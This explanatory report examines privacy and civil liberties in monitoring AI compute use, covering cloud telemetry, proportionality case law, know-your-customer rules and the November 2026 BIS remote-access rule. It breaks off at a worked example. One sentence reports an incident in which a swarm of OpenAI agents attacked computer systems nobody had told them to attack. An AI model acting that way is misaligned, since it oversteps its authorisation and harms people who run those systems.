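# Privacy and civil liberties in monitoring the use of AI computing power

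## What compute monitoring reveals, and about whom

Compute monitoring is the collection of information about who uses the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI), how much of it they use, where, and for what. "Compute" is short for this computing power, which here mostly means specialised chips in large data centres. Governments want the information to enforce export controls and to oversee the most capable AI models. Cloud companies already hold much of it for business reasons, and chip makers have begun to collect some of it too. The same information can expose a company's plans or a private person's data, so designing a monitoring scheme also involves making decisions about privacy.

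The main reasons for monitoring compute are dangerous models and smuggled chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, expect new and possibly harmful capabilities to appear first in models that take very large amounts of compute to build, and note that officials often depend on what developers choose to report about themselves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is also easier to oversee than data and algorithms, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that few companies make and that draw a lot of power. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to send chips there. A customer in China can also rent chips that stay in a third country.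 The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) gave that gap as its reason for a new rule on remote access in November 2026.

### Chips, models and rented machines

An AI chip is a processor that performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed to draw images. Each calculation, usually one multiplication or addition, is called an operation. Researchers count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are operations on numbers that can have a fractional part. A server, or node, holds several chips. Many nodes connected by a fast network form a cluster, and a data centre houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling. The largest models need clusters of tens of thousands of chips or more.

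To train a model, a developer feeds it a large body of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its output. Those numbers, called the model weights, are what the developer paid for, and anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, the model. Running the finished model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training and inference are both workloads, a general term for jobs run on the chips.

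Laws tend to single out large training runs by counting operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its general reporting threshold at 10²⁶. US export rules instead use total processing performance (TPP), which measures how fast a chip can work, not how much work it has done. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers therefore scores 16,000, close to the rating of NVIDIA's widely used H100. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remote access rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. That is the total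 for about 750 such chips.

Many developers rent their chips from a compute provider. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as the largest, with Oracle, IBM and CoreWeave among the smaller ones. Customers commonly pay by the GPU-hour, with separate charges for storage and network traffic, so a provider has to measure use to bill them. It also needs telemetry, the measurements that chips and servers report while they run. NVIDIA's description of its monitoring software gives typical examples: spikes in power draw, how busy the chips and their memory are, hotspots, and errors that point to a failing part.

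Almost every proposal uses a few cryptographic terms. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Others can check it to confirm who issued a message and that the message arrived unaltered. Each advanced AI chip carries a unique key that lets others verify which chip it is.

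### Five levels of information

The information a monitoring scheme might collect falls into five levels, here in rising order of intrusion.

| Level | Examples | Who usually has it now | Who would newly get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, payment details, IP address, owners | The compute provider | A government agency |
| Quantity used | Number and type of chips, hours, dates | The compute provider | A regulator, perhaps other providers |
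| Chip location | Serial number, site | The data centre's operator; the exporter, for the first delivery | The chip maker, export-control officials |
| Type of workload | Training, inference, non-AI work | Some providers, by inference from telemetry | A regulator, or an outsider who can measure power draw |
| Content | Code, training data, weights, users' requests | The customer | The provider, and through it the government |

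Providers know a lot about who their customers are. The privacy policies that Heim and colleagues examined cover names, identity documents, bank and tax details, IP addresses, time zones, and web cookies that describe sites a user visited earlier. Providers already share some of this with fraud-prevention firms, marketing contractors and governments that make a valid legal demand. Routine reporting to a government would be new. Under a rule that BIS drafted in January 2024, providers would have reported a foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses whenever that customer trained certain large models. Customers can fake much of this information, and a serious attempt to find out who really owns a customer would mean collecting facts that the provider never needed for billing.

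Quantity is harder to fake, because the provider measures it. If a customer rents 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), the most they can perform is 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips never run at full speed the whole time, and at 40 per cent of capacity the total would be about 10²⁵, which is the European threshold. The provider can work this out from the invoice alone, but the invoice does not show whether the customer trained one large model or a hundred small ones, so the figure is only an upper bound on any single run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that usage records cover only the provider's own services. They leave out chips that a company runs on its own premises, and they do not reveal when a customer spreads work over several providers. Detecting such a customer requires combining the records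 of competing firms.

A data centre's operator knows where its chips are, but others quickly lose track of them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that NVIDIA sells partly through server builders, distributors and resellers, and that the filings BIS receives show what exporters shipped over time, which can differ from what is in a building today. Chip tracking would help others locate the chips. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's servers and streams telemetry to a cloud service that NVIDIA provides. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company said it would require "neoclouds" (smaller cloud firms that specialise in AI chips) outside the US to use the software, so that BIS can audit the identity and location of the chips.

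A provider can identify the type of workload without reading anything the customer wrote. Training at scale keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate and produces regular patterns of traffic between them, while inference involves steady external traffic. Heim and colleagues learned from six interviews with commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 that providers often already collect such measurements to tune their services. Software trained on one public data set told AI workloads apart with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator.

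An outsider may also be able to tell what kind of work a chip is doing. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a current probe to the power supply of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Using only power draw, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before. The signal from a hall with thousands of chips running different jobs is much messier. But encryption does not hide how much electricity a chip draws, so customers who encrypt every file may still reveal what kind of work they are doing.

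By design, providers typically cannot inspect a customer's code, data or weights. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) compared the promises of the three largest providers. Amazon and Microsoft let customers keep sole control of their encryption keys. Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent unless the law compels disclosure, and Microsoft bars its staff from customer data by default. Google's terms are looser and allow it to process data to "provide, secure, and monitor" its services. All three also offer confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator even while the chips process it. Lu found no public evidence that any of the three examines the models customers train.

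A rule can move down this list without anyone fully intending it. The 2024 draft mostly required identity information, but it covered only models whose capabilities could help with malicious cyber activity, and it did not say how to determine those capabilities. Lu reads it as requiring providers to report only what they already knew. But a provider that wanted to be sure whether a model had those capabilities would have had to look inside the workload.

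The ranking is also rough because invasiveness depends on the method of checking as well as the fact being checked. An on-site inspection and a location check by signal delay can both show where a chip is, but an inspector walking through a server hall sees much more than serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald rate the inspection as invasive and the signal-delay check as not invasive.

### Personal privacy, trade secrets and state secrecy

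Debates about compute monitoring often use "privacy" for several interests that need different protection.

European data protection law closely guards individuals' privacy but, as Heim and colleagues observe, puts far fewer constraints on information about companies. Companies' main concern is trade secrets. AI developers now withhold even the amount of compute used for their flagship models, because a rival could use the figure to work out how much money it would take to catch up. Sastry and colleagues worry that the risk of a leak grows with each official who receives this information. Customers also fear the compute provider itself, which may be building competing models. Removing names from records helps protect people but does almost nothing for companies, because very few firms in the world would fit an anonymous entry for 50,000 chips running at one site for three months.

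Compute monitoring can also expose state secrets. A government may let its own regulator see usage records but refuse to share them with a foreign one, particularly if they come from military data centres. A country that held a register of where the world's AI chips are would have intelligence about all the others. Heim and colleagues expect that American cloud companies could lose public-sector customers abroad if oversight is carried out through them.

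Freedom of research and speech is the easiest interest to overlook, because monitoring can harm it even when no data leaks. Someone who expects an official to judge the purpose of an experiment may not run it. Lu therefore distinguishes requiring a provider to report objective figures, such as processing power used or the length of a training run, from requiring its opinion on whether a customer's model is dangerous. Sastry and colleagues, who favour using compute to govern AI, concede that the same tools could be used to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

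Most proposals for monitoring compute would hardly affect ordinary people as customers, because they target computing on a much larger scale. Heim and colleagues aim at workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small users and non-AI chips. But individuals rent chips too, sometimes one at a time, and there are real arguments for monitoring them. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Regulators who take that result seriously will be tempted to lower the threshold, and even a fixed threshold will cover more users as chips get cheaper. Identity checks can affect small customers even sooner if providers run them when a customer opens an account, before anyone knows how much compute that person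 will use.

Monitoring can also reveal people who never rented a chip. A company's file contains the names of its staff and owners. More seriously, the workload may be full of personal data, as when a hospital trains a model on patient records or a chatbot answers thousands of people's questions about their health and marriages. Records of identity and quantity reveal the hospital and the chatbot company, but only access to content exposes the patients and users. That is a strong reason to treat the step from workload type to content as the largest of the five.

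Designing or judging a monitoring scheme involves a series of decisions that depend on each other. The first is whether the danger justifies monitoring at all, because that determines how much intrusion is acceptable in the later steps. The designer then has to choose which records providers must keep and report, and how to check chip locations and workloads where records are not enough. Cryptographic proofs may reduce what customers have to disclose, and limits enforced by the chip itself may replace some reporting if the public will accept controls built into hardware. US constitutional law and European data protection law narrow the options further. Any scheme still possible within these constraints needs a custodian for the records, firm limits on their reuse and, for data centres abroad, terms on which a foreign government would admit inspectors.

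## Deciding whether monitoring is justified

Compute monitoring takes some privacy from companies and people who have mostly done nothing wrong, so a government needs a good enough reason to do it. The proportionality test is the standard way in human rights law to weigh that reason against the loss of privacy. Courts developed the test mostly in cases about wiretaps, police files and intercepted messages, so applying it to AI chips means arguing by analogy.

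### The steps of the test

Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that the United States has ratified and China has signed but not ratified, bans "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy and correspondence. According to the UN committee that interprets the treaty, even interference permitted by law can be "arbitrary" if it is unreasonable in the circumstances. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is more specific, allowing interference only if it is in accordance with the law, pursues a listed aim such as national security, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The "Necessary and Proportionate" principles, which a coalition of privacy groups published in 2013, have no legal force, but they address surveillance in more detail than the treaties do.

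Together these texts yield six questions:

1. Legal basis: does a published law authorise the monitoring, clearly enough that customers can tell when officials may use it?
2. Legitimate aim: is the purpose one that the law accepts, such as national security or preventing crime?
3. Suitability: will the information actually help?
4. Necessity: could something less intrusive work about as well?
5. Balance: if not, is the gain worth the harm to everyone the measure touches, including people nobody suspects?
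6. Safeguards: who approves the monitoring, who supervises it, when must officials delete the records, and where can people complain?

Almost any proposal has a legitimate aim. Necessity is much harder to show, and the texts differ on how strictly to apply it. Under the privacy groups' principles, a government must prove that surveillance is the only means available, or the one least likely to infringe rights. The European Court of Human Rights, which enforces the Convention, gives governments a "margin of appreciation", or some freedom to choose how to protect national security. It then looks closely at the safeguards. A scheme could therefore satisfy the Court and still fail the principles.

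Whether monitoring is justified also depends on whom it targets. Article 8 protects companies to some extent, but the Court gives governments more latitude with them than with individuals. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), it upheld tax inspectors' demand for a copy of a server that several companies shared. Human rights law therefore protects an AI developer's trade secrets less than it protects the people whose data passes through the developer's chips.

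### Two European rulings on surveillance

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights examined how British intelligence services intercepted international internet traffic in bulk. The court held that governments may use bulk interception against serious external threats, and that because the purpose is prevention, they don't need to suspect a particular person beforehand. But the judges unanimously found that the British system violated Article 8. A minister approved the warrants, but a body independent of the executive should have done so. The applications did not state which categories of search terms analysts would use, and analysts could search for a named individual without first getting separate internal approval.

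The Court treated surveillance as a process that grows more intrusive as agencies move from collecting and storing data to searching it automatically, having analysts read the results, and keeping or sharing what they found. It required "end-to-end safeguards", with a fresh assessment of necessity and proportionality at each stage. Compute monitoring has similar stages. A provider stores usage records, software flags some of them, an official opens a customer's file, and another agency asks for a copy. A good reason for storing the records would not necessarily justify the later steps.

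The Court also refused to assume that data about communications is less intrusive than their content. In bulk, such data can reveal where people go, what they browse and whom they talk to. Usage records can likewise be intrusive even if they contain no code, but not all of them are. A log showing that a company used 20,000 chips in March reveals little about anybody's private life, while an individual renter's payments and IP addresses, combined across several providers, could reveal a lot.

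*Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) concerned a law that required messaging services to store everyone's messages for six months and data about those messages for a year, give the security services access, and help decrypt anything users had encrypted. The security service had asked Telegram for the means to decrypt messages linked to six phone numbers. Telegram refused because those users had turned on end-to-end encryption, for which only the sender and recipient hold the keys, and complying would have weakened that encryption for everyone.

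The European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia on all three duties. The court held that storage alone interfered with the user's rights, even without evidence that officials had looked at the messages, and that the state was responsible even though a private company stored them. So a government can't avoid the proportionality test by leaving records with cloud providers. Direct access was "particularly prone to abuse" because officers never had to show the company a court's authorisation. The duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would expose all users to reach a few suspects.

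The Court's wording is narrower than the general ruling against weakening encryption that EFF, a US digital-rights group, describes. The Court declined to examine Telegram's ordinary chats, which do not use end-to-end encryption by default, because neither side had made submissions about them. The closest parallel in the cloud to end-to-end encrypted chats is a customer who alone holds the encryption keys, or who uses confidential computing to keep the provider out. Making a provider redesign its service so that it could read such a customer's work would raise the same problem as the Russian law. *Podchasov* does not settle whether a provider can be made to hand over files it can already read.

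### Three proposals put to the test

A law could require cloud providers to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁶ operations, giving the customer's name, the chip-hours and the dates. This register would help show who can train the most capable models, though it would miss chips that developers own unless owners had to report too. Few customers would be on it because so much computing is expensive. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it would cost at least $100 million in the cloud, and the rental price and chip speed in their footnote imply about $500 million. Having developers report themselves would be less intrusive, but a developer with something to hide would stay silent, so there is a good case for requiring reports from providers as well. If the law fixes the threshold and limits who can see the register, the proposal has a good chance of being justified.

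Identity checks on all renters are harder to justify, and whether they are justified depends on their aim. BIS's draft rule of January 2024 came fairly close to requiring such checks, since providers would have had to verify the identities of all foreign account holders and their real owners. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) identified three purposes behind the rule: stopping hackers from renting American servers, closing a gap in the chip controls on China, and watching for dangerous AI models.

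A hacker may need only one cheap server, so checking every customer at least suits the problem of hacking, although hackers are also the customers most likely to use a false name. Checking a student who rents a single chip for a weekend does nothing to find whoever is training a very large model, and checking only customers above a size threshold would find them with far less intrusion. Export controls fall somewhere between, since a buyer can split a large order among many small accounts. A government that wants universal identity checks therefore has to justify them by the threat of hacking, not by the danger of frontier models, which are the most capable at any given time.

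Inspecting content gives the best evidence of what a model is for. Officials can't tell from chip-hours whether a model was trained to design vaccines or pathogens. But they could also learn this by less invasive methods, including questioning the developer, testing the finished model, and protecting employees who report wrongdoing. The privacy groups' principles would require officials to show a court that a serious threat is highly probable and that less invasive methods have failed or would be futile. A search of one customer based on specific evidence can meet that standard, but routine inspection of every large customer can't, because officials would have no evidence against most of them. Routine inspection would also expose the patients and chatbot users whose data is in the workload.

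### False alarms

With automated screening, software could scan everyone's usage, and officials would look only at the customers it flagged. Most of those customers would be innocent, even if the detector were very accurate, because dangerous customers are rare.

Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that 5 of 10,000 customers are dangerous. A detector catches all 5 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,995, or about 100 customers. Officials therefore receive about 105 names, and about 19 in 20 of them are innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent, the overall error rate of the workload classifier that Heim and colleagues discussed, there would be about 500 false alarms and only about one in a hundred flagged customers would be dangerous.

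Whether 100 false alarms are acceptable depends on what is done to the customers who are flagged. If an official phones each one to ask what the chips are for, that takes a few weeks, which is very little effort for stopping a catastrophe. If the provider suspends their accounts or opens their files, 100 innocent businesses lose service or privacy so that 5 dangerous ones can be found. The sensible response is to start with the simplest question and reserve anything more intrusive for the few customers who can't answer it.

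Screening fewer customers also helps. If the danger requires enormous amounts of compute and only 200 customers use that much, the same detector produces about 2 false alarms instead of 100. This is the best argument for a high threshold, but it fails if some dangerous customers use less compute. No real detector would catch all 5 dangerous customers, especially once customers learned what triggers it.

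Older surveillance programmes provide some evidence on this. In a 2015 resolution that the European Court of Human Rights quotes in *Podchasov*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly cited independent US reviews that found mass surveillance did not appear to have helped prevent terrorist attacks. The Assembly added that mass surveillance diverted resources from work that might prevent them. Phone records are a poor guide to who is planning an attack, whereas a large training run cannot happen without compute. I therefore expect this evidence to count far more against universal identity checks than against monitoring a short list of very large users.

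### Who supports how much monitoring

Academic advocates of compute oversight propose less monitoring than their critics tend to fear. Sastry and colleagues would apply identity checks only to direct buyers of very large amounts of computing power, review the thresholds at least once a year, and give customers access to the courts. Where the technology allows, a regulator might learn only whether the rules were followed. Their main argument is that the law usually lets people act and makes them pay for any harm afterwards, which doesn't work when the harm is so large that nobody could pay for it. They think only dangers of that kind justify controls in advance.

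That is a strong reason for acting early, but it doesn't establish that compute is the right thing to watch. Sastry and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat human experts with less than 10²³ operations, under a thousandth of the usual US threshold. The 2023 executive order set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. At the prices Sastry and colleagues assumed, a run of that size costs around $500,000, which a well-funded university lab could afford. So concern about one of the dangers people most want to prevent has already lowered the threshold to a level that could bring ordinary researchers under monitoring. Sastry and colleagues accept that small models will need other policies.

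In July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, according to the text reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not specify which tools. Rivals who agree to slow down will want proof that the others have done so, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, responded to the letter by recommending that the US and China prepare verification measures. The letter strengthens the case that monitoring has a legitimate aim, but it includes no guidance on how much data to collect.

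Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed legislation in November with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the speed limit would be a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Checking that a company has waited requires somebody to know what its chips are working on, which total chip-hours would not reveal. Evaluators with the access of an employee could find out. Such access is much more intrusive than a register, but it affects only a handful of developers and not cloud customers.

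The evidence for urgency also suggests focusing on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two main reasons for urgency. One was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Every regulator already knew that OpenAI was training large models, and checking the identities of cloud customers would not have helped prevent the attack. Embedded evaluators might have prevented it, but they can work only in companies that have been identified. A register of very large users of computing power would help find the rest.

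Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's warnings could be true despite this commercial interest, but a government should not base its case for monitoring on them alone. The Parliamentary Assembly's 2015 resolution described the same difficulty with surveillance agencies and their contractors, where officials struggle to judge how serious a threat is without relying on the groups that stand to gain from the response.

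Cloud companies object mainly on practical grounds. Allison and Triolo recount that an earlier attempt to write customer-identity rules stalled amid industry resistance, after President Trump ordered them in January 2021. They also point out that the 2024 draft called for details that providers may not have, such as a customer's history of security breaches, so providers would probably have to pass on whatever the customer told them. This is a good objection to collecting those details, since passing them on doesn't verify them, but it doesn't apply to chip-hours, which the provider measures itself.

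Lu, a civil-liberties critic, accepts the reporting of objective figures on compute use but opposes compelled access to content and duties to build decryption tools. Lu could therefore accept a narrow register, as could Sastry and colleagues, so their positions are closer than their reputations suggest. Adam Thierer and Jeremy Howard, whom Sastry and colleagues cite as critics, have a deeper objection. They fear that central control over computation concentrates power, which better encryption would not prevent. A government that knows who has the most compute knows whom to pressure, even if it never reads their code. Sastry and colleagues reply that the supply of AI chips is already extremely concentrated in private hands. That weakens the objection a little, but cloud companies lack a government's power to prosecute.

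Critics also argue that surveillance should be hard work. The European Information Society Institute, which intervened in *Podchasov*, told the Court that the cost and labour of targeted investigations are an advantage because they force the authorities to choose whom to investigate. I find this persuasive against routine inspection of content. The argument is weaker when nobody knows whom to suspect, and the first sign of a secret training run may well be the compute it uses. This is the best justification for keeping some general record of compute use, but it justifies only as much detail as is needed to prompt a question.

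Allison and Triolo suggest that such a record might need to contain little. Developers would report large training runs to their own governments, which would share selected details under agreed rules. Cloud companies would confirm that the customer had filed a notification, without routinely sending Washington sensitive information about foreign customers' work. This would ease the worries of allies such as France, where a group of AI experts warned President Macron that the American draft threatened privacy and trade secrets. The plan is weaker for customers in countries outside the agreement, because a provider would have no notification to confirm. A government that wanted more from customers in participating countries would have to show what the extra information would let it detect.

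## Choosing what providers must know and report about customers

Know-your-customer rules began in banking, where they require a bank to find out who is behind an account before moving that person's money. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed applying the idea to compute providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They wanted the US government and industry to agree on a compute threshold high enough to leave most developers unaffected, and to adjust it as the technology changed.

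BIS's January 2024 draft dropped that threshold for identity checks. Even for large training runs, providers would have reported details better suited to catching hackers, such as payment sources and IP addresses. These help an investigator trace someone who rented a server under a false name, but they reveal almost nothing about a training run.

The draft was still a proposal in December 2024, when The Asia Group wrote in *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) that it expected the Commerce Department to try to update the draft before the end of the year. No final version appears to have followed. When President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order, the training reports lost their legal basis, but the identity checks still rested on an order he had issued in January 2021.

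Later rules stopped listing fields. In January 2026 BIS set conditions for selling certain advanced chips to China. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely, and licence applicants must list remote users with ties to certain countries (Federal Register, 2026). A duty like this leaves the provider to decide how much to collect, and a provider that fears a penalty for missing something will probably ask for more than any list would have required.

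### How the November 2026 rule works

Chinese companies could legally rent restricted chips abroad because BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule mostly keeps that position. It regulates the chips rather than the rental. Under section 744.24, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute.

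The licence requirement applies to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. It also applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that already has its chips also needs a licence if it later starts to supply such customers above the threshold. One that was doing so before the rule appeared has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

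The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not reach a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would reach such a company by letting BIS regulate remote access itself, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips, and expects the bill to require more customer checks. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises companies to prepare to document each transaction, which would be far more detailed than what the November rule's threshold requires.

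The threshold for "significant" is more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 each. A cluster of that size can perform 7.5 × 10¹⁷ 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent of capacity, it would need about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore covers customers who are far from able to train a frontier model. This is deliberate, since the stated purpose of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to control compute for running advanced models as well as training them.

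A limit on speed also doesn't account for how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company would exceed the limit by renting 800 H100s for a weekend but not by renting 700 for three years, which would give it almost 500 times as much computing.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to customers combined, which is probably the rule's most important ambiguity for privacy. The summary of BIS's rule refers to data centres that supply significant compute to "companies" from the listed countries, while the detailed explanation refers to supplying "an entity". A provider can ignore small customers if the limit applies to each one separately. But a hundred Chinese customers with eight H100s each would exceed a combined limit, so the provider would have to establish the nationality of everyone who rents even a single server.

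**Ownership.** Whether a customer needs a licence depends on where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. But BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to check for something much broader, "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries. If an investor in Shanghai holds 5 per cent of a French start-up with no Chinese parent, the start-up needs no licence, but a careful provider would still record the investor's name.

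A related BIS rule gives an idea of the work involved. It extends the restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by such companies. Paul Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* warned that screening names would no longer be enough, and that companies might have to trace the owners of resellers, joint-venture partners, financiers and end users. The government's own screening tool was inadequate for this. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027, but the November rule already calls for similar research by providers.

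What a data centre learns about its customers may also reach the companies that export chips to it. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on what it knows about who will use the chips, so it has a reason to ask the data centre for its customer list. Some exporters have their own cloud businesses and may compete for those customers. The data centre could avoid naming its customers by certifying that it supplies no more than a stated amount to companies from the listed countries.

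**Reports on American companies.** The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must report it. These reports cover who receives the chips, so they could show BIS how fast an American cloud company is expanding in Malaysia, which is a trade secret. They need not name the customers who later rent the chips. NVIDIA's separate tracking requirement is meant to show where chips are after they arrive.

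The end-use licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS exempts these systems on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it makes the need for a licence depend on what the customer runs. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H100s in Brazil. The data centre needs no licence if the chips pick products for shoppers, but it does if the retailer trains a language model on them, even though the invoice is the same.

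Under US export regulations, a provider can't protect itself by not asking, because "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider that accepts the retailer's word while its own telemetry suggests a large training run is taking a legal risk, so it has a reason to look more closely. An exemption intended to lighten the rule therefore pushes providers beyond recording who customers are and how much computing they use, towards finding out what they run.

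The least intrusive way to handle this is to require customers to sign a declaration and update it if the use changes. Providers could then investigate only when something contradicts the declaration, and technical methods of classifying workloads can limit how much providers see. Customers who don't want to explain their work should be able to give up the exemption and have the data centre apply for a licence instead. The application would still have to describe the end use, but the details would go to a licensing officer rather than a supplier who may be a competitor.

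The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but parts of it could still change, because it is an "interim final rule" and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster single out the threshold and the way it adds up chips as subjects for comment. Clarification is more important than usual because BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

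### Designing a minimal report

A field belongs in a report if a different answer would change what the regulator does next. The table applies this test to the register discussed in the previous section, which would list customers who may have performed more than 10²⁶ operations.

| Field | January 2024 draft | November 2026 rule | Minimal report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's name | Reported | Provider needs it to check ownership | Registered company name |
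| Owners | Provider verifies the real owners | Provider looks for direct and indirect ties to listed countries | Ultimate parent and its country |
| Payment details | Reported | Irrelevant to the licence test | None |
| Email, telephone, IP addresses | Reported | Irrelevant to the licence test | None |
| Amount of compute | Matters only through the training of a covered model | Above or below 12,000,000 TPP | A range of operations over 12 months |
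| Use | Whether a model could help with cyberattacks | Whether the exemption for recommender systems applies | None |

The regulator needs the customer's name so it can ask questions, and the parent company's name so it can add up computing use across subsidiaries. A list of shareholders does not help with either. The provider can check the ownership structure and report only the result.

IP addresses and payment details are harder to leave out. An export-control official could reasonably suspect that a company registered in Singapore is a front if it has a bank account in Hong Kong and its administrators log in from Shenzhen, and the minimal report would show none of this. But these fields also expose the habits of individual employees, and anyone setting up a front will know how to hide an IP address. It is better for the provider to check for such contradictions when it verifies the customer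 and keep the underlying data to itself. If an official later has a specific reason to doubt the customer's identity, they can request that customer's data. US constitutional law determines whether the government can demand even the routine report without a warrant.

The provider can convert chip-hours into operations using a published table of chip speeds and report the quantity as a range, such as 1 to 3 × 10²⁶. If the range leaked, it would still show that the company is among the largest users, but a rival couldn't use it to work out the cost of a model to within 10 per cent, as it might with an exact count of chip-hours. Reports should also keep dates vague, for example by naming only the quarter, because a rival that learns that a developer's use fell sharply on 14 March can guess that a training run has ended and a new model is coming.

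For the November rule, the report could be even smaller. The rule depends on whether a customer with a Chinese parent has more than 12,000,000 TPP at its disposal, so the provider can answer yes or no without giving a figure.

Aggregate reporting suits customers below the threshold. A provider could report that it has 40 customers from a given country who together rent 3,000 chips, without naming any of them. The regulator would notice if that total doubled in a quarter. But totals don't protect privacy when a group is very small, since the total for a country with one customer is that customer's record. The provider should merge groups below a minimum size, perhaps five customers, and any group in which one customer accounts for nearly all the use.

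Providers need to keep at least a year of monthly totals, because a training run can last many months. The regulator could delete a report after two years unless it has an open inquiry. Providers would find deletion harder, because US export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years. Data that a provider gathers to satisfy the November rule may therefore stay on file long after it stops being useful. This is a good reason to limit what providers collect rather than rely on later deletion.

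### Ruling out a training run from the bill

Suppose a company rented 3,000 H100s for 90 days and nothing else in the past year. The regulator wants to know whether the company could have used 10²⁶ operations to train a model, but the provider has only the bill.

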